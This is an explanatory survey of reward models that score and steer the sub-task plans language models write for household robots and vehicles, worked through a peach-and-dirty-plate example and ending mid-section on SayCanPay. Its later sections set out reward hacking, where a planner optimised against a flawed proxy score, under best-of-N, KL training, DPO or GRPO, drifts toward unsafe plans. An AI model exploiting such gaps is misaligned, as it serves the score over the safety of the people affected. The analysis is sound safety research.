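# Reward models for steering the sub-task plans that language models write for robots and vehicles

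## How a language model plans for a machine, and where a reward enters

Most robots and automated vehicles follow programs that engineers wrote for one kind of job. With a large language model, a person can instead give an instruction in ordinary words. The model (the planner) writes a list of smaller tasks (the sub-task plan), and the machine's control routines (its skills) carry them out one after another. Vision-language models, which take camera images as well as text, can also base the plan on a view of the room or the road.

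Such plans usually read well, but they may still be unsafe, slow or not what the person wanted. One way to address this is to score the plan, or what the machine did with it, and use the score to pick better plans or train a better planner. A reward model is a learned function that produces such a score.

### The peach and the soiled plate

*SafeBranch* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot told to put the peach from the fridge on the plate. The plate is dirty, and the fridge should not be left open. A person would wipe the plate first and close the fridge afterwards without thinking about it. For the planner, these are two extra steps that the plan may or may not include.

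The prompt in *SafeBranch* gives the planner pictures of the surroundings, the instruction, a list of objects, the actions so far and the available skills, such as OPEN, WIPE, PLACE_ON_TOP and CLOSE. The planner returns one skill at a time, with the objects it applies to and a short reason. In a good run, the planner chooses to open the fridge, wipe the plate, place the peach on the plate and close the fridge, then returns DONE, which ends the task. Grasping the peach is not a separate step because the placing skill includes it, so the right size for a step depends on what the skills can do.

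For *IS-Bench*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 161 simulated household scenarios that share a set of eighteen skills. After each skill is carried out, the simulator renders new images and the action is added to the history. The planner then uses the images and the history to write the next step. Each skill has a fixed effect in the simulation, so a failure is more likely to come from the plan than from a physical error such as a slipping gripper.

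Other planners write the whole list before the machine moves. The robot system in *SEES* (2026) uses an unmodified Gemma 4 31B model to turn the instruction and three images of the initial scene into an ordered list of short instructions. On 64 test cases from the RoboCasa365 benchmark, 63 of the plans passed as a whole. That is a good result for the plans as written, but it doesn't show how well they work when something goes wrong during execution, such as a drawer sticking.

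A vision-language-action model could in principle skip the plan and go straight from instruction to motion. But according to *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026), such models are reliable on short, concrete subgoals about things in view and do worse when an instruction requires reasoning, such as counting or handling an "if". *HiVLA* (2026) leaves that reasoning to a vision-language planner, which picks the next sub-task and marks where in the image it applies. A separate action model generates the motion.

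The feedback after each step matters because skills can fail and their preconditions can be unmet. In an example from *RePlan-Bot* (2026), an agent has to chill a tomato and put it in the microwave. Without the module that revises the plan, the agent keeps pushing the tomato against the closed microwave door. The household agent in *When Robots Do the Chores* (2026) has a separate critic. When an action fails, the critic either sends a brief correction to the component that runs the skills or hands the sub-goal back to the planner.

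### What makes a plan good

A plan is safe if it creates no hazard while it is carried out and leaves none at the end. Lu and colleagues define this precisely by tying each safety condition to a risky action. Some conditions must hold before the action, such as a plate being clean before food touches it. Others must hold afterwards, such as the stove being off once cooking is over, and these make up about three quarters of the 388 risks in the benchmark. A run counts as a safe success only if it reaches the goal and meets every condition its actions triggered.

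The timing matters. If the robot sets the peach down first and wipes the plate later, the plate at the end looks clean, and a check of the final state alone would pass the run. (Lu and colleagues make the point with an apple.)

Efficiency is simpler, since it means taking few steps and little time. The reference plans in IS-Bench have 2 to 15 steps, with an average just under six. Usefulness means that the machine reaches the goal in the way the user prefers, which is much harder to write down. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, observe that the quality of physical behaviour is often subjective or depends on small consequences, such as a napkin tearing while the robot folds it. They work with data from RoboArena, where human evaluators score each robot run from 0 to 100 and explain their preferences in words. Their reasons include how firmly the robot held the object and exactly where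 it put it.

A plan can do well on two of these and fail on the third. In one run from *SafeBranch*, the robot opens the fridge, puts the peach on the dirty plate and signals DONE. It follows the literal instruction in the fewest steps, but leaves food on a dirty plate and the fridge open. In another run, the robot safely puts the peach where it belongs, wiping the plate first and closing the fridge afterwards, but then keeps repeating the placement and never ends the task. A plan would fail on usefulness alone if the robot took a clean plate from the rack, which is no slower than wiping, when the person wanted the peach on the plate already on the table.

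Models often complete IS-Bench tasks unsafely. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model from 2025, completed 66.5 per cent of the tasks but only 27.3 per cent safely, even though the prompt included a general reminder about hazards. A prompt that made the models list the risks before planning raised safety by 9.3 per cent on average but lowered task success by 9.4 per cent. Newer models may do better on both. A single score for plan quality can hide this trade-off, and anyone who designs a reward has to decide how much of one quality to give up for another.

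### What produces the score

The most direct way to score a run is for a person to watch it, but people are slow and expensive, so most systems use a substitute.

A checker is a program that tests a plan or its outcome against written rules. In IS-Bench, each safety rule exists both as a sentence and as a logical expression about the state of the simulator, so "the stove is off" becomes a test of the stove's switch. A checker can also return a number that shows how far a result is inside or outside a limit. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour, gives the example of a rule that a gripper must close within 0.25 metres of the table. Closing at 0.05 metres scores higher than closing at 0.2 because it is further inside the limit, and closing at 0.3 gives a negative score. Checkers take little compute and give the same result each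 time. However, they cover only what somebody thought to write down, and many need exact facts about objects, which are available in a simulator but can only be estimated from camera images.

A learned reward model is a neural network that engineers train to produce the score. Tian and colleagues define it, for robots, as a function that takes the instruction and the sequence of camera images and returns a number for each moment, measuring how well the behaviour fits the instruction. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, sorted 114 methods by what their outputs mean and found that the name covers quite different quantities. For the peach task, one model might return the probability that the peach is on the plate, another the percentage of the task completed, another a verdict on which of two runs was better, and another the seconds remaining.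 A reader therefore needs to know which quantity a model returns before interpreting a score such as 0.8.

General-purpose models can also act as judges without being trained to. An engineer gives the model the task, an image and an action, with a prompt that defines the scale. One of the comparison methods in *SafeBranch* uses the planner's own underlying model this way to return a safety score between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means uncertainty and values below 0.3 mean clear danger. This is convenient, but as Wan and colleagues point out, engineers can compare a model trained on a robot's data with real outcomes on that same robot. A judge with only general training has to work on new robots and tasks before any such comparison is available.

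Wan and colleagues conclude that a high score is less informative about the task when judgements are easier to obtain, earlier and more frequent. This is a pattern in the literature they sorted, not a measured law. A checker inside a simulator seems to be a partial exception because its judgements are both easy to obtain and exact, at least while its rules match what people care about.

### Before or after the machine moves

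A plan-level reward scores a plan or a step as written, so it can penalise a plan that puts PLACE_ON_TOP before WIPE without waiting for the robot to act. Text2Motion, a planning system that Wan and colleagues describe, scores a language model's proposed sequence of skills by whether the robot could execute it. Lee and colleagues also check a proposed action against some safety rules before it runs, for instance when a robot is about to touch an electrical outlet with wet hands.

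When a plan is scored before the robot carries it out, the relevant fact may not be known yet. In one IS-Bench scene, the plate is in a cabinet, and its stains are visible only after the robot opens the door. A plan written before then would contain no wiping step, and a score based on the same first image would not reflect the omission.

An execution-level reward scores what the machine did, using video, sensors or a simulator. The score can reflect a stain that appeared late or a peach that rolled off the plate, but outside a simulator it comes too late to keep the peach from falling.

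A score can cover one step or the whole plan. Reaching the goal is a property of the whole run, while safety, Lee and colleagues argue, depends on a few safety-critical steps, where there is both a safe and an unsafe way to continue the task. In the peach task, one such step comes when the robot is ready to place the peach but the plate is still dirty. A single low score for the run would not show that the problem started there. Step scores would, but they require judging half-finished work, and a useful step can look like a setback. Liang and colleagues mention a robot that draws back to get a better grip, which a score based on distance to the goal may count as lost progress.

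### Four uses of a score

In the simplest use of a reward, the planner proposes several next steps and the machine carries out the one with the highest score. A comparison method in *SafeBranch* generates two candidates, runs each for one step in the simulator, scores the resulting scene, restores the simulator and commits to the better one. Each decision takes roughly 24 to 30 seconds.

A more ambitious use of the score is to train the planner. The score determines which outputs become more likely, and after training the planner can work without anything scoring its plans. A score can also filter training data, so that the planner learns only from examples that pass. Lee and colleagues had a language model review 743 candidate pairs of safe and unsafe actions, and it accepted 675. A pair passed only if the safe action was executable, kept the task moving, removed the hazard and relied on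 information the planner would have.

Lastly, a score can determine during execution whether a sub-task is finished. *VP-VLA* (2026) describes a robot system that uses a separate prompt to decide this, and its decisions became more accurate when the input included the gripper's state. If the system decides too early that a sub-task is finished, the robot might close the fridge before taking out the peach.

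Some of these uses need more accurate scores than others. Liang and colleagues note that only the order of the candidates matters when choosing among them, so a reward model that scores them all too high does no harm. A completion test depends on the actual score, because the machine moves on once the score crosses a threshold. Training needs the most accurate scores, because it pushes the planner towards whatever earns reward, including plans that are scored too high by mistake.

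### The same arrangement in a vehicle

In driving, the planner often outputs a meta-action, a decision in words such as "slow down and keep lane". Another component converts this into a trajectory, the vehicle's path and speed over the next few seconds. Safety here means avoiding collisions and situations that lead to them, efficiency means making progress, and usefulness includes taking the right route and giving passengers a tolerable ride. A plan-level reward scores the meta-action, and an execution-level reward scores the trajectory after a simulator or the vehicle has run it. A vehicle told to "slow down" could brake gently or too late, so a meta-action can score well even if the resulting driving is poor.

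Engineers can add a check on a trajectory before the vehicle follows it. Wan and colleagues describe fail-safe motion planning, in which the vehicle follows its intended trajectory only while a second one branches off it and leads to a state from which the vehicle can stay safe. People also supply a judgement when they take over. In HG-DAgger, a training method tested in simulated and real driving, a driver takes over when the car enters an unsafe state, and the driver's corrections become training examples.

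### How physical tasks differ from chat

Much of this method comes from chatbots, where a bad answer can usually be discarded and another generated easily, but some physical harm cannot be undone. Lee and colleagues build their training pairs by rewinding the simulator to the step that caused a violation and trying again, which is impossible when a real robot breaks a glass. They recommend studying irreversible hazards in simulation or stopping the action before it starts. They have not yet validated the method on real hardware.

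Failures are also hard to collect. Bad text is abundant and easy to generate, as Tian and colleagues note, but a robot's mistakes take time to produce and may damage the machine. Many failures never reach a public dataset, because imitation learning calls for expert demonstrations and its practitioners filter out the rest. A reward model may therefore have trained on many examples of a robot placing a peach correctly and very few of a robot dropping one.

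A reward model can see all of a chatbot's answer, but it may not see everything a robot does, because the robot's arm can block the camera's view of, say, a plate. Liang and colleagues labelled 1,117 videos of real robots and found that over a third of the single-camera views gave only partial or insufficient evidence for judging the task. None of the 27 evaluators they tested had a way to report that the evidence was inadequate. More cameras would solve only part of the problem. In a test by Tian and colleagues, a robot had to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl in full view of the camera, but all three reward models gave the run high scores.

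## What theory says about steering a planner by reward

How much harm a wrong score does depends on how the system uses it. We can work this out by hand for a small version of the peach task.

Suppose the planner can write only three plans. Plan A opens the fridge, grasps the peach, places it on the dirty plate and returns DONE. It has four steps, counting the grasp separately, and two violations, because food touches a dirty plate and the fridge stays open. Plan B also wipes the plate and closes the fridge, so it has six steps and no violations. Plan C does nothing. Without steering, the planner writes A with probability 0.70, B with 0.25 and C with 0.05. These numbers are illustrative.

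The reward is 1 for reaching the goal, minus 0.05 for each step and a penalty λ for each violation. Plan A's reward is then 0.80 − 2λ, plan B's is 0.70 and plan C's is 0. B avoids A's two violations but takes two more steps, which lower its reward by 0.10, so B scores higher than A only if λ is above 0.05. Most of what follows uses λ = 0.2, which gives A a reward of 0.40.

### From comparisons to scores

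A designer could simply pick a value for λ. The alternative is to infer rewards from people's choices between pairs of plans. Such judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every plan has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person choosing B over A depends only on the gap between the two scores:

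P(B over A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(B)) + exp(r(A))) = σ(r(B) − r(A))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5. With λ = 0.2, the gap between B and A is 0.30, so the model predicts that people choose B only 57 per cent of the time. If people chose B 95 per cent of the time, the gap would have to be about 2.9 to match. Engineers train a reward model by adjusting a network until it gives high probability to the choices people made. For each pair, they minimise −log σ(r(w) − r(l)), where w is the preferred plan and l the rejected one.

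The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every plan for an instruction doesn't change the result. Comparisons can therefore show which of two plans is better, but not whether either is good enough. They are enough to choose among candidates but not to test whether a task is complete.

The model also gives each plan a single number, so it cannot represent circular preferences, where plan A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Pooled judgements can be circular even when each person's are consistent, for instance if one person cares most about speed, another about hygiene and a third about not disturbing the kitchen.

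### Choosing among candidates

In best-of-N selection the planner writes N plans and the machine carries out the one with the highest score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive exactly how often each output wins, assuming a finite number of possible outputs and no ties. Plan y wins if every sample scores no higher than y, except when every sample scores lower. Its probability of winning is therefore

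(chance that one sample scores no higher than y)^N − (chance that one sample scores lower than y)^N

If the scores are correct, B ranks highest, and the machine carries it out if at least one of the N samples is B. The chance of this is 1 − 0.75^N, which is 68 per cent for four candidates, 90 per cent for eight and 99 per cent for sixteen.

If the scorer misses both of A's violations, A scores 0.80 and beats B. A's chance of being chosen from N candidates is then 1 − 0.30^N, which is 99 per cent for four candidates. The true reward, which counts the violations, averages 0.455 if the robot follows the first plan the planner writes. This average falls with every extra candidate, to about 0.43 with two and 0.40 with four.

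*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines reward hacking for selection methods as what happens when, beyond some threshold, more selection keeps raising the score but leaves the true reward lower than it was at the threshold. In the peach example, the threshold is a single candidate. If the scorer were less badly mistaken, a few candidates would raise the true reward before more candidates lowered it.

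*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that best-of-N with an imperfect reward model leads to reward hacking once N is large. A well-chosen N can still be optimal, but only under a strict condition on coverage, which is how much probability the original model gives to good answers. The paper also proposes a more cautious selection rule whose performance doesn't drop as N grows.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about best-of-N by measuring success as a win rate, or how often the chosen answer beats one from the original model. By this measure, best-of-N with a properly tuned N is optimal under mild conditions, though it remains vulnerable to reward hacking unless it is modified. On either measure, engineers should tune N against trusted judgements rather than make it as large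 as their computers allow.

In Tian and colleagues' selection rule, the robot chooses the action whose resulting camera images have the highest expected reward. To score an action with an execution-level reward, the system therefore has to simulate or predict those images before the robot moves, and any error in the prediction adds to the error in the score.

### Training with a penalty for change

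Selection leaves the planner as it was. Training changes the probabilities themselves, usually with a penalty that keeps the new planner close to the original one. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If π₀ is the original planner and π the new one, the divergence is the sum over all plans y of π(y) · log(π(y)/π₀(y)). It is zero when the two planners are the same. Training then looks for the planner that maximises

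average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give the solution, which earlier work had already derived:

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each plan's weight starts as its original probability, and every additional β of reward multiplies that weight by e, about 2.7.

With λ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, A has a weight of 0.70 · exp(4), or about 38. B has 0.25 · exp(7), or about 274, and C stays at 0.05. Dividing by the total raises B from 0.25 to about 0.88 and lowers A from 0.70 to 0.12. If the scorer misses both violations, A's weight becomes 0.70 · exp(8), or about 2,087, and A rises to about 0.88 instead. The average true reward is 0.66 with the correct scorer. With the mistaken one it is 0.43, which is slightly worse than with no training.

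A scorer can also err by raising false alarms. Suppose a cautious designer sets λ = 0.5 and the scorer raises two on plan B. A now earns −0.20 and B earns −0.30, so C, which is to do nothing, has the highest reward. At β = 0.1 the planner still writes A about 60 per cent of the time and C about 32 per cent, because A was so common to begin with. At β = 0.02 it writes C more than 99 per cent of the time.

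The KL penalty therefore favors whatever the original planner tends to write, including its mistakes. Always writing A would give a divergence of 0.36, compared with 1.39 for always writing B. At β = 0.1, this means a designer has to penalize violations more heavily. B earns more reward than A once λ exceeds 0.05, but the trained planner writes B more often than A only once λ exceeds about 0.10.

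A low starting probability is a bigger obstacle. If B had started at 0.1 per cent, with the difference added to A, the same training with a correct scorer would have raised it to only about 2 per cent. In this theory, a plan with zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward, so steering can make a planner wipe the plate more often only if it already had some chance of writing that step.

Researchers often use the same divergence to compare selection with training. Beirami and colleagues prove that a common formula for the KL divergence of best-of-N, log N − (N − 1)/N, is only an upper bound. The formula is close to the true value when the model rarely repeats an output, but a planner with a short list of skills repeats outputs often. For the peach planner with four candidates and a correct scorer, the formula gives 0.64, while the true value is 0.44. As N increases, the formula grows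 without limit, but the true value for this planner never exceeds 1.39.

### DPO and GRPO

DPO follows from the solution above with a little algebra. Rafailov and colleagues solve it for the reward:

r(y) = β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β · log Z

They then put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula. Both plans in a pair answer the same instruction, so Z is the same for both and cancels out. That removes the one quantity that would have been expensive to compute. For a preferred plan w and a rejected plan l, the loss becomes

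−log σ( β · log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − β · log(π(l)/π₀(l)) )

The change in the planner's own probabilities replaces the separate reward model. In the peach example, correct training raises the probability of B from 0.25 to 0.88 and lowers that of A from 0.70 to 0.12. Putting the unrounded values into the brackets gives 0.30, which is exactly the gap between the rewards of B and A.

Each DPO training step makes the preferred plan more likely and the rejected one less likely, with larger changes for pairs that the planner currently ranks in the wrong order. DPO keeps the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model and does not correct mistakes in the pairs. If the person comparing A and B had not known about the dirty plate and had chosen the shorter plan, DPO would have trained the planner to skip the wipe.

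GRPO doesn't need preference pairs. The planner writes several plans for the same task, a reward model or checker scores each one, and training compares each score with the rest of the group. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) use it with a formal checker in *SLoSa*, a method for training small robot planners. The advantage of plan i is

(reward of plan i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + ε)

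where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Plans with positive advantages become more likely. In a group of four with three copies of A and one of B, the rewards are 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.70. B's advantage is about 1.73, and each A has −0.58.

If the scorer misses the violations, the rewards are 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.70, and the advantages are the same size with their signs reversed. The gap in reward shrinks from 0.30 to 0.10, but dividing by the standard deviation removes that difference. A small scoring mistake that puts A just ahead of B therefore pushes the planner toward A as hard as a large one would. When the scorer catches the violations, raising λ from 0.06 to 0.5 makes no difference in a group that contains only these two plans, because B is ahead at both values.

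When all the plans in a group have the same reward, their rewards give no information about which is better. About 24 per cent of the peach planner's groups of four are like this, and nearly all of them are four copies of A. Xu and colleagues leave these groups out of the update, so a planner that always makes the same mistake would learn nothing about it from GRPO.

### Three ways to combine safety with other aims

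The reward in the peach example is a weighted sum, so saving steps or completing the task can make up for a violation. With λ = 0.2, one violation lowers the score as much as four steps do, so a plan that saves more than four steps by leaving the fridge open scores higher. Completing the task offsets five violations, before counting steps. Plan A, which succeeds unsafely, also scores higher than doing nothing, and λ has to exceed 0.40 to reverse that. λ therefore determines both how much inconvenience the robot should accept to avoid a hazard and whether it should act at all, and a designer may want different values for these two decisions.

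A constraint separates safety from the price list. The designer sets a budget, such as an average of at most 0.1 violations per run, and asks for the highest reward from goals and steps within it. A standard method still uses a weighted sum, but it adjusts the weight during training. That weight is the Lagrange multiplier:

new λ = max(0, old λ + learning rate × (measured violations − budget))

The penalty grows while the planner is over budget and shrinks while it is under. In the peach example, without a KL penalty, the best solution writes B in 95 per cent of runs and A in 5 per cent. This uses the whole budget, because each run of A saves two steps. The multiplier settles at 0.05, where A and B give the same reward after the penalty. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the multiplier would have to reach about 0.25 to overcome the planner's tendency to write A.

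The planner can trade safety for speed only until it reaches the budget. However, a budget set on the average allows a few very bad runs if many clean ones offset them. The budget's effect also depends on what counts as a violation. If all violations go into a single count, an open fridge counts as much as a lit stove, unless the designer gives each hazard its own budget. SafeVLA, a method for robot action models, uses explicit safety costs in this way. Lee and colleagues did not compare their method with it, because the varied household hazards in IS-Bench would have required defining new costs.

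A strict ordering puts safety first and considers the goal only among equally safe plans, so saving steps can never make up for a violation. Xu and colleagues approximate such an ordering with bands of reward. A successful plan earns 1, a safe plan that misses the goal earns between −0.3 and −0.1, and a plan that violates a safety rule earns between −0.6 and −0.4. Plans that the robot cannot execute or the checker cannot parse rank below all of these. Within a band, the reward depends on how much closer the plan brought the robot to its goal. Under these rules, plan B would earn 1, doing nothing would earn −0.2, and plan A would earn −0.4. Plan A is at the top of its band because it reaches the goal, but it still ranks below doing nothing.

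The bands rank single plans strictly, but training uses average reward, so useful plans can still offset unsafe ones. A planner that always does nothing averages −0.2. One that writes B in one run out of five and A in the other four averages −0.12, although it is unsafe 80 per cent of the time. If those were the only choices, maximising the average would favour the second planner. A true ordering of safety above usefulness would avoid this. But if every plan carries some small risk, any difference in risk would then outweigh any amount of usefulness, and a robot that never moves would often rank highest.

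The table shows which plan each rule selects without a KL penalty. Its strict ordering breaks ties by number of steps.

| Rule | Correct scores | Scorer misses A's violations | Scorer raises two false alarms on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, λ = 0.5 | B | A | C |
| At most 0.1 violations per run on average | B in 95% of runs, A in 5% | A | C in 95% of runs, A in 5% |
| Strict ordering | B | A | C |

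All three rules depend on the same count of violations, and none corrects errors in it. A weighted sum with a smaller λ is less sensitive to false alarms, but at λ = 0.2 and with two false alarms on B, the robot would carry out A, which is little or no improvement.

### Which step was at fault

A plan that wipes the plate but leaves the fridge open gets the same score as one that closes the fridge but skips the wipe. Both have five steps and one violation, so with λ = 0.2 both score 0.55. The score doesn't show which hazard occurred or which step caused it. Working out which step raised or lowered the score is the problem of credit assignment.

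GRPO as described above gives every step in a plan the same advantage. Plan A's advantage of −0.58 therefore makes the planner less likely to open the fridge and grasp the peach, although plan B needs both steps. With enough samples, B's positive advantage offsets this penalty on the steps they share. But in a longer plan, one bad step causes more harmless steps to be penalized, and training needs more samples to distinguish them from the bad one.

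Preferences between whole runs have the same weakness. Lee and colleagues write out what DPO compares when one run is safe and the other unsafe. At each step t, it takes the difference

log π(safe run's step t | safe run's history) − log π(unsafe run's step t | unsafe run's history)

and adds these differences over the whole run. Once the two runs diverge, their histories differ, so most of the sum compares choices made in different situations. What the planner needs to learn is narrower: with the peach in hand and a dirty plate in view, wiping should be more likely than placing. Lee and colleagues therefore compare two actions after an identical history. Imitating safe runs supplies only half of this comparison, since the planner sees the wipe but never the mistake that the wipe prevents.

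Another response is to reward useful steps directly, but a poorly chosen bonus creates new problems. Suppose the robot gets an extra 0.10 each time it wipes the plate, and every step carries a penalty of 0.05. Each wipe then adds a net 0.05, so the plan with the highest total reward is to wipe forever.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to give such hints safely. The designer assigns a potential Φ to every state of the world, a number for how promising the state is. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns a bonus of

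γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the factor by which the reward discounts later steps (1 means no discounting). Let Φ be 0.10 when the plate is clean and 0 when it is dirty. With γ = 1, the first wipe earns 0.10 and a second earns nothing, because the plate was already clean. If the plate gets dirty again, the robot loses 0.10. Over a whole run the intermediate terms cancel, which leaves the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. The designer sets the potential to zero once the task has ended, so only the starting value remains, and that is the same for every plan.

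Shaping of this kind changes when the reward arrives but not how plans rank by total reward, so the best plan stays the best however the world responds to the robot's actions. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other form of bonus that depends only on the states and the action can guarantee this without knowledge of how the world responds. The result fits with training under a KL penalty, because Rafailov and colleagues proved that adding the same amount to the reward for every answer to an instruction leaves the optimal model unchanged. Potentials also help with the robot that draws back to get a better grip, since it loses some reward as it moves away and earns it back on the next approach.

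The guarantee fails if a run stops at a time limit and the final potential is never removed. A robot can then gain reward by ending in a state that only looks promising. Shaping also preserves mistakes in the original reward. If the scorer misses plan A's violations, plan A still scores highest, with or without a bonus for a clean plate.

### When the reward leaves something out

Some omissions from a reward are unavoidable. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares rewards with contracts between people, which leave cases out because covering all of them would be impossible or too expensive. Researchers use "proxy" for the reward that a system actually optimises and "true reward" for the one that would include everything people care about.

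*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a proxy reward that omits some of the things a person values. In its model, the world has several continuous attributes. More of each is better, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The proxy includes only some attributes, and the robot keeps improving it as long as it can. If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because the robot can earn more reward by moving resources from those attributes to the ones in the proxy.

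Their main theorem gives two conditions under which this makes the person worse off by an arbitrarily large amount. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to produce the loss. In an example with four attributes, true utility eventually fell below its starting level no matter which two attributes the proxy included.

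A planner with a fixed list of skills meets only some of these assumptions. A fridge door is either open or closed, and leaving it open does limited harm. The number of plans up to a given length is finite, so the loss cannot grow without limit. Optimizing the reward can still sacrifice attributes it omits. If the reward ignores the door and penalizes extra steps, the highest-reward plan leaves the door open. Continuous driving fits the assumptions better, because a vehicle rewarded for progress but not for its distance from cyclists can gradually give up that distance to make more progress.

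Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine remedies. One is for the robot to hold every omitted attribute at its starting value, so that gains in the proxy are real gains. In the kitchen, this rule would make the robot close the fridge, which was closed at the start, but it would also keep the plate dirty. Another is for a person to keep revising the proxy to include whatever matters most at the time. This guarantees improvement as long as the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up.

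Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy reward is safe to optimise. They call a proxy hackable if switching from one policy (way of behaving) to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. In one example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which are all equally valuable to clean. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot follows fixed plans. Rewarding only the attic makes the proxy hackable, because cleaning the attic alone then scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

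Their central theorem concerns sets of policies whose action probabilities can vary freely, at least within some small range. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if either reward gives every policy the same value. The proof relies on average reward being a linear function of how often each action occurs in each state. If two linear functions never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders over such a range, they must rank all the policies identically, unless one of them is constant.

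A fixed list of skills does not remove this problem, because a language model chooses among the skills with probabilities. Suppose the true penalty for a violation is 0.3 and the proxy uses 0.2. Both rewards rank B above A and A above C, but they can still disagree about which planner is better. A planner that always writes A gets a proxy reward of 0.40 and a true reward of 0.20. One that writes B 40 per cent of the time and otherwise does nothing gets 0.28 on both. Switching from this cautious planner to the unsafe one therefore raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

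The result is different for a finite set of policies, such as those available to a deterministic planner that can write only a limited number of plans. Skalse and colleagues prove that such a set always has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward, but the proof doesn't show whether a particular reward model is one. They also say their definition is arguably too strict, because a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking. Training may never visit the pair of policies that the proxy ranks wrongly. They advise training in a controlled setting and validating the resulting policy before deployment.

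*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that the definition is too restrictive and proposes another, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out formally. Under the new definition, the proxy must correlate with the true reward when the original policy is acting, and it is hackable if fully optimising it gives a lower true reward than the original policy had. The peach scorer that misses both violations meets this definition too. With λ = 0.2, its scores have a correlation of about 0.42 with the true rewards across the original planner's plans, but it ranks plan A highest, and A's true reward is 0.40, below the original average of 0.455. This seems the more useful test for deciding whether to steer a planner at all, because it compares the outcome with leaving the planner alone.

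*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits the proxy reward into the true reward plus an error, and shows that how far a KL penalty can limit the damage depends on how often very large errors occur. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, a model can reach any average proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original model and gaining nothing in true reward. It can do this by very rarely producing an output with an enormous error. The larger the error, the more rarely the model needs to produce such an output, and the smaller the KL penalty becomes.

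If the error and the true reward are independent of each other and both light-tailed, weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit, provided the true reward has no upper limit.

Strictly speaking, neither theorem applies to a planner with a fixed list of skills and a limit on plan length. It has finitely many plans, so its rewards and errors can't be infinite. Kwa and colleagues make the same point about language models with limited input, but note that a few very large values can have nearly the same effect as infinite ones.

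Suppose a faulty learned scorer gives a score of 10 to a nonsensical plan that the peach planner writes once in 10,000 tries. With β = 0.1, always writing that plan gains more than 9 in reward and incurs a penalty of only 0.92, so the trained planner writes almost nothing else. If the designer caps all scores at 1, the plan's probability falls to about 0.7 per cent. Capping takes little effort, and it sacrifices little when the task has a natural maximum, such as a peach on a clean plate.

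Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for chat. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, and a search for inputs with extreme scores found no score large enough to cause the problem. These results are weak evidence about networks that score robot plans or videos.

Independence is the harder assumption to meet, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that it holds in practice. They construct a case in which the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward, yet selecting for ever higher scores doesn't increase true reward. The errors are large only for outputs of middling quality, so those outputs get the highest scores. In the peach example, the scorer that misses violations has an error of 0.40 on plan A and none on plan B. A missed violation always raises the score of an unsafe plan, so the error cannot be independent of safety. Capping the scores at 1 doesn't help,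 because A's mistaken score is only 0.80.

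## Experiments that score candidate sub-tasks while the plan is being made

A planner can propose a sensible step that the robot cannot carry out from where it is. SayCan, a robot system from 2022, corrects for this without changing the planner's weights. For each skill, it multiplies the probability that the language model assigns to that skill as the next step by a learned estimate of the chance that the skill will succeed in the robot's current state. The robot carries out the skill with the highest product, and then SayCan scores all the skills again.

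Suppose the fridge in the peach task is still closed, and the language model gives 0.6 to placing the peach on the plate and 0.3 to opening the fridge. If placing has a 5 per cent chance of success and opening has a 90 per cent chance, multiplying the two scores gives 0.03 for placing and 0.27 for opening, so the robot opens the fridge. This method would not account for the plate being dirty, because a robot can place a peach on a dirty plate as reliably as on a clean one.

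Grounded Decoding, from 2023, scores individual tokens (words or parts of words) rather than whole steps. As the language model writes a step, the method combines each token's probability with scores for feasibility, safety or a user's preferences. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Planner* that Grounded Decoding's safety score was hand-crafted, so it could cover only the hazards its designers had thought of.

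### A learned score for efficiency

SayCan also ignores the length of the plan. A step can be likely and feasible but still take the robot on a detour. Hazra, Zuidberg Dos Martires and De Raedt (2023), in *SayCanPay*, added a third score to address this. Their planner computes three numbers for each candidate step:

- Say is the probability that the language model gives to the step.
- Can estimates whether the step's preconditions hold, such as a door being unlocked before the robot walks through it.
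- Pay estimates how much the step helps to reach the goal quickly.

The score of a candidate is

log(p_say · p_can · p_pay)

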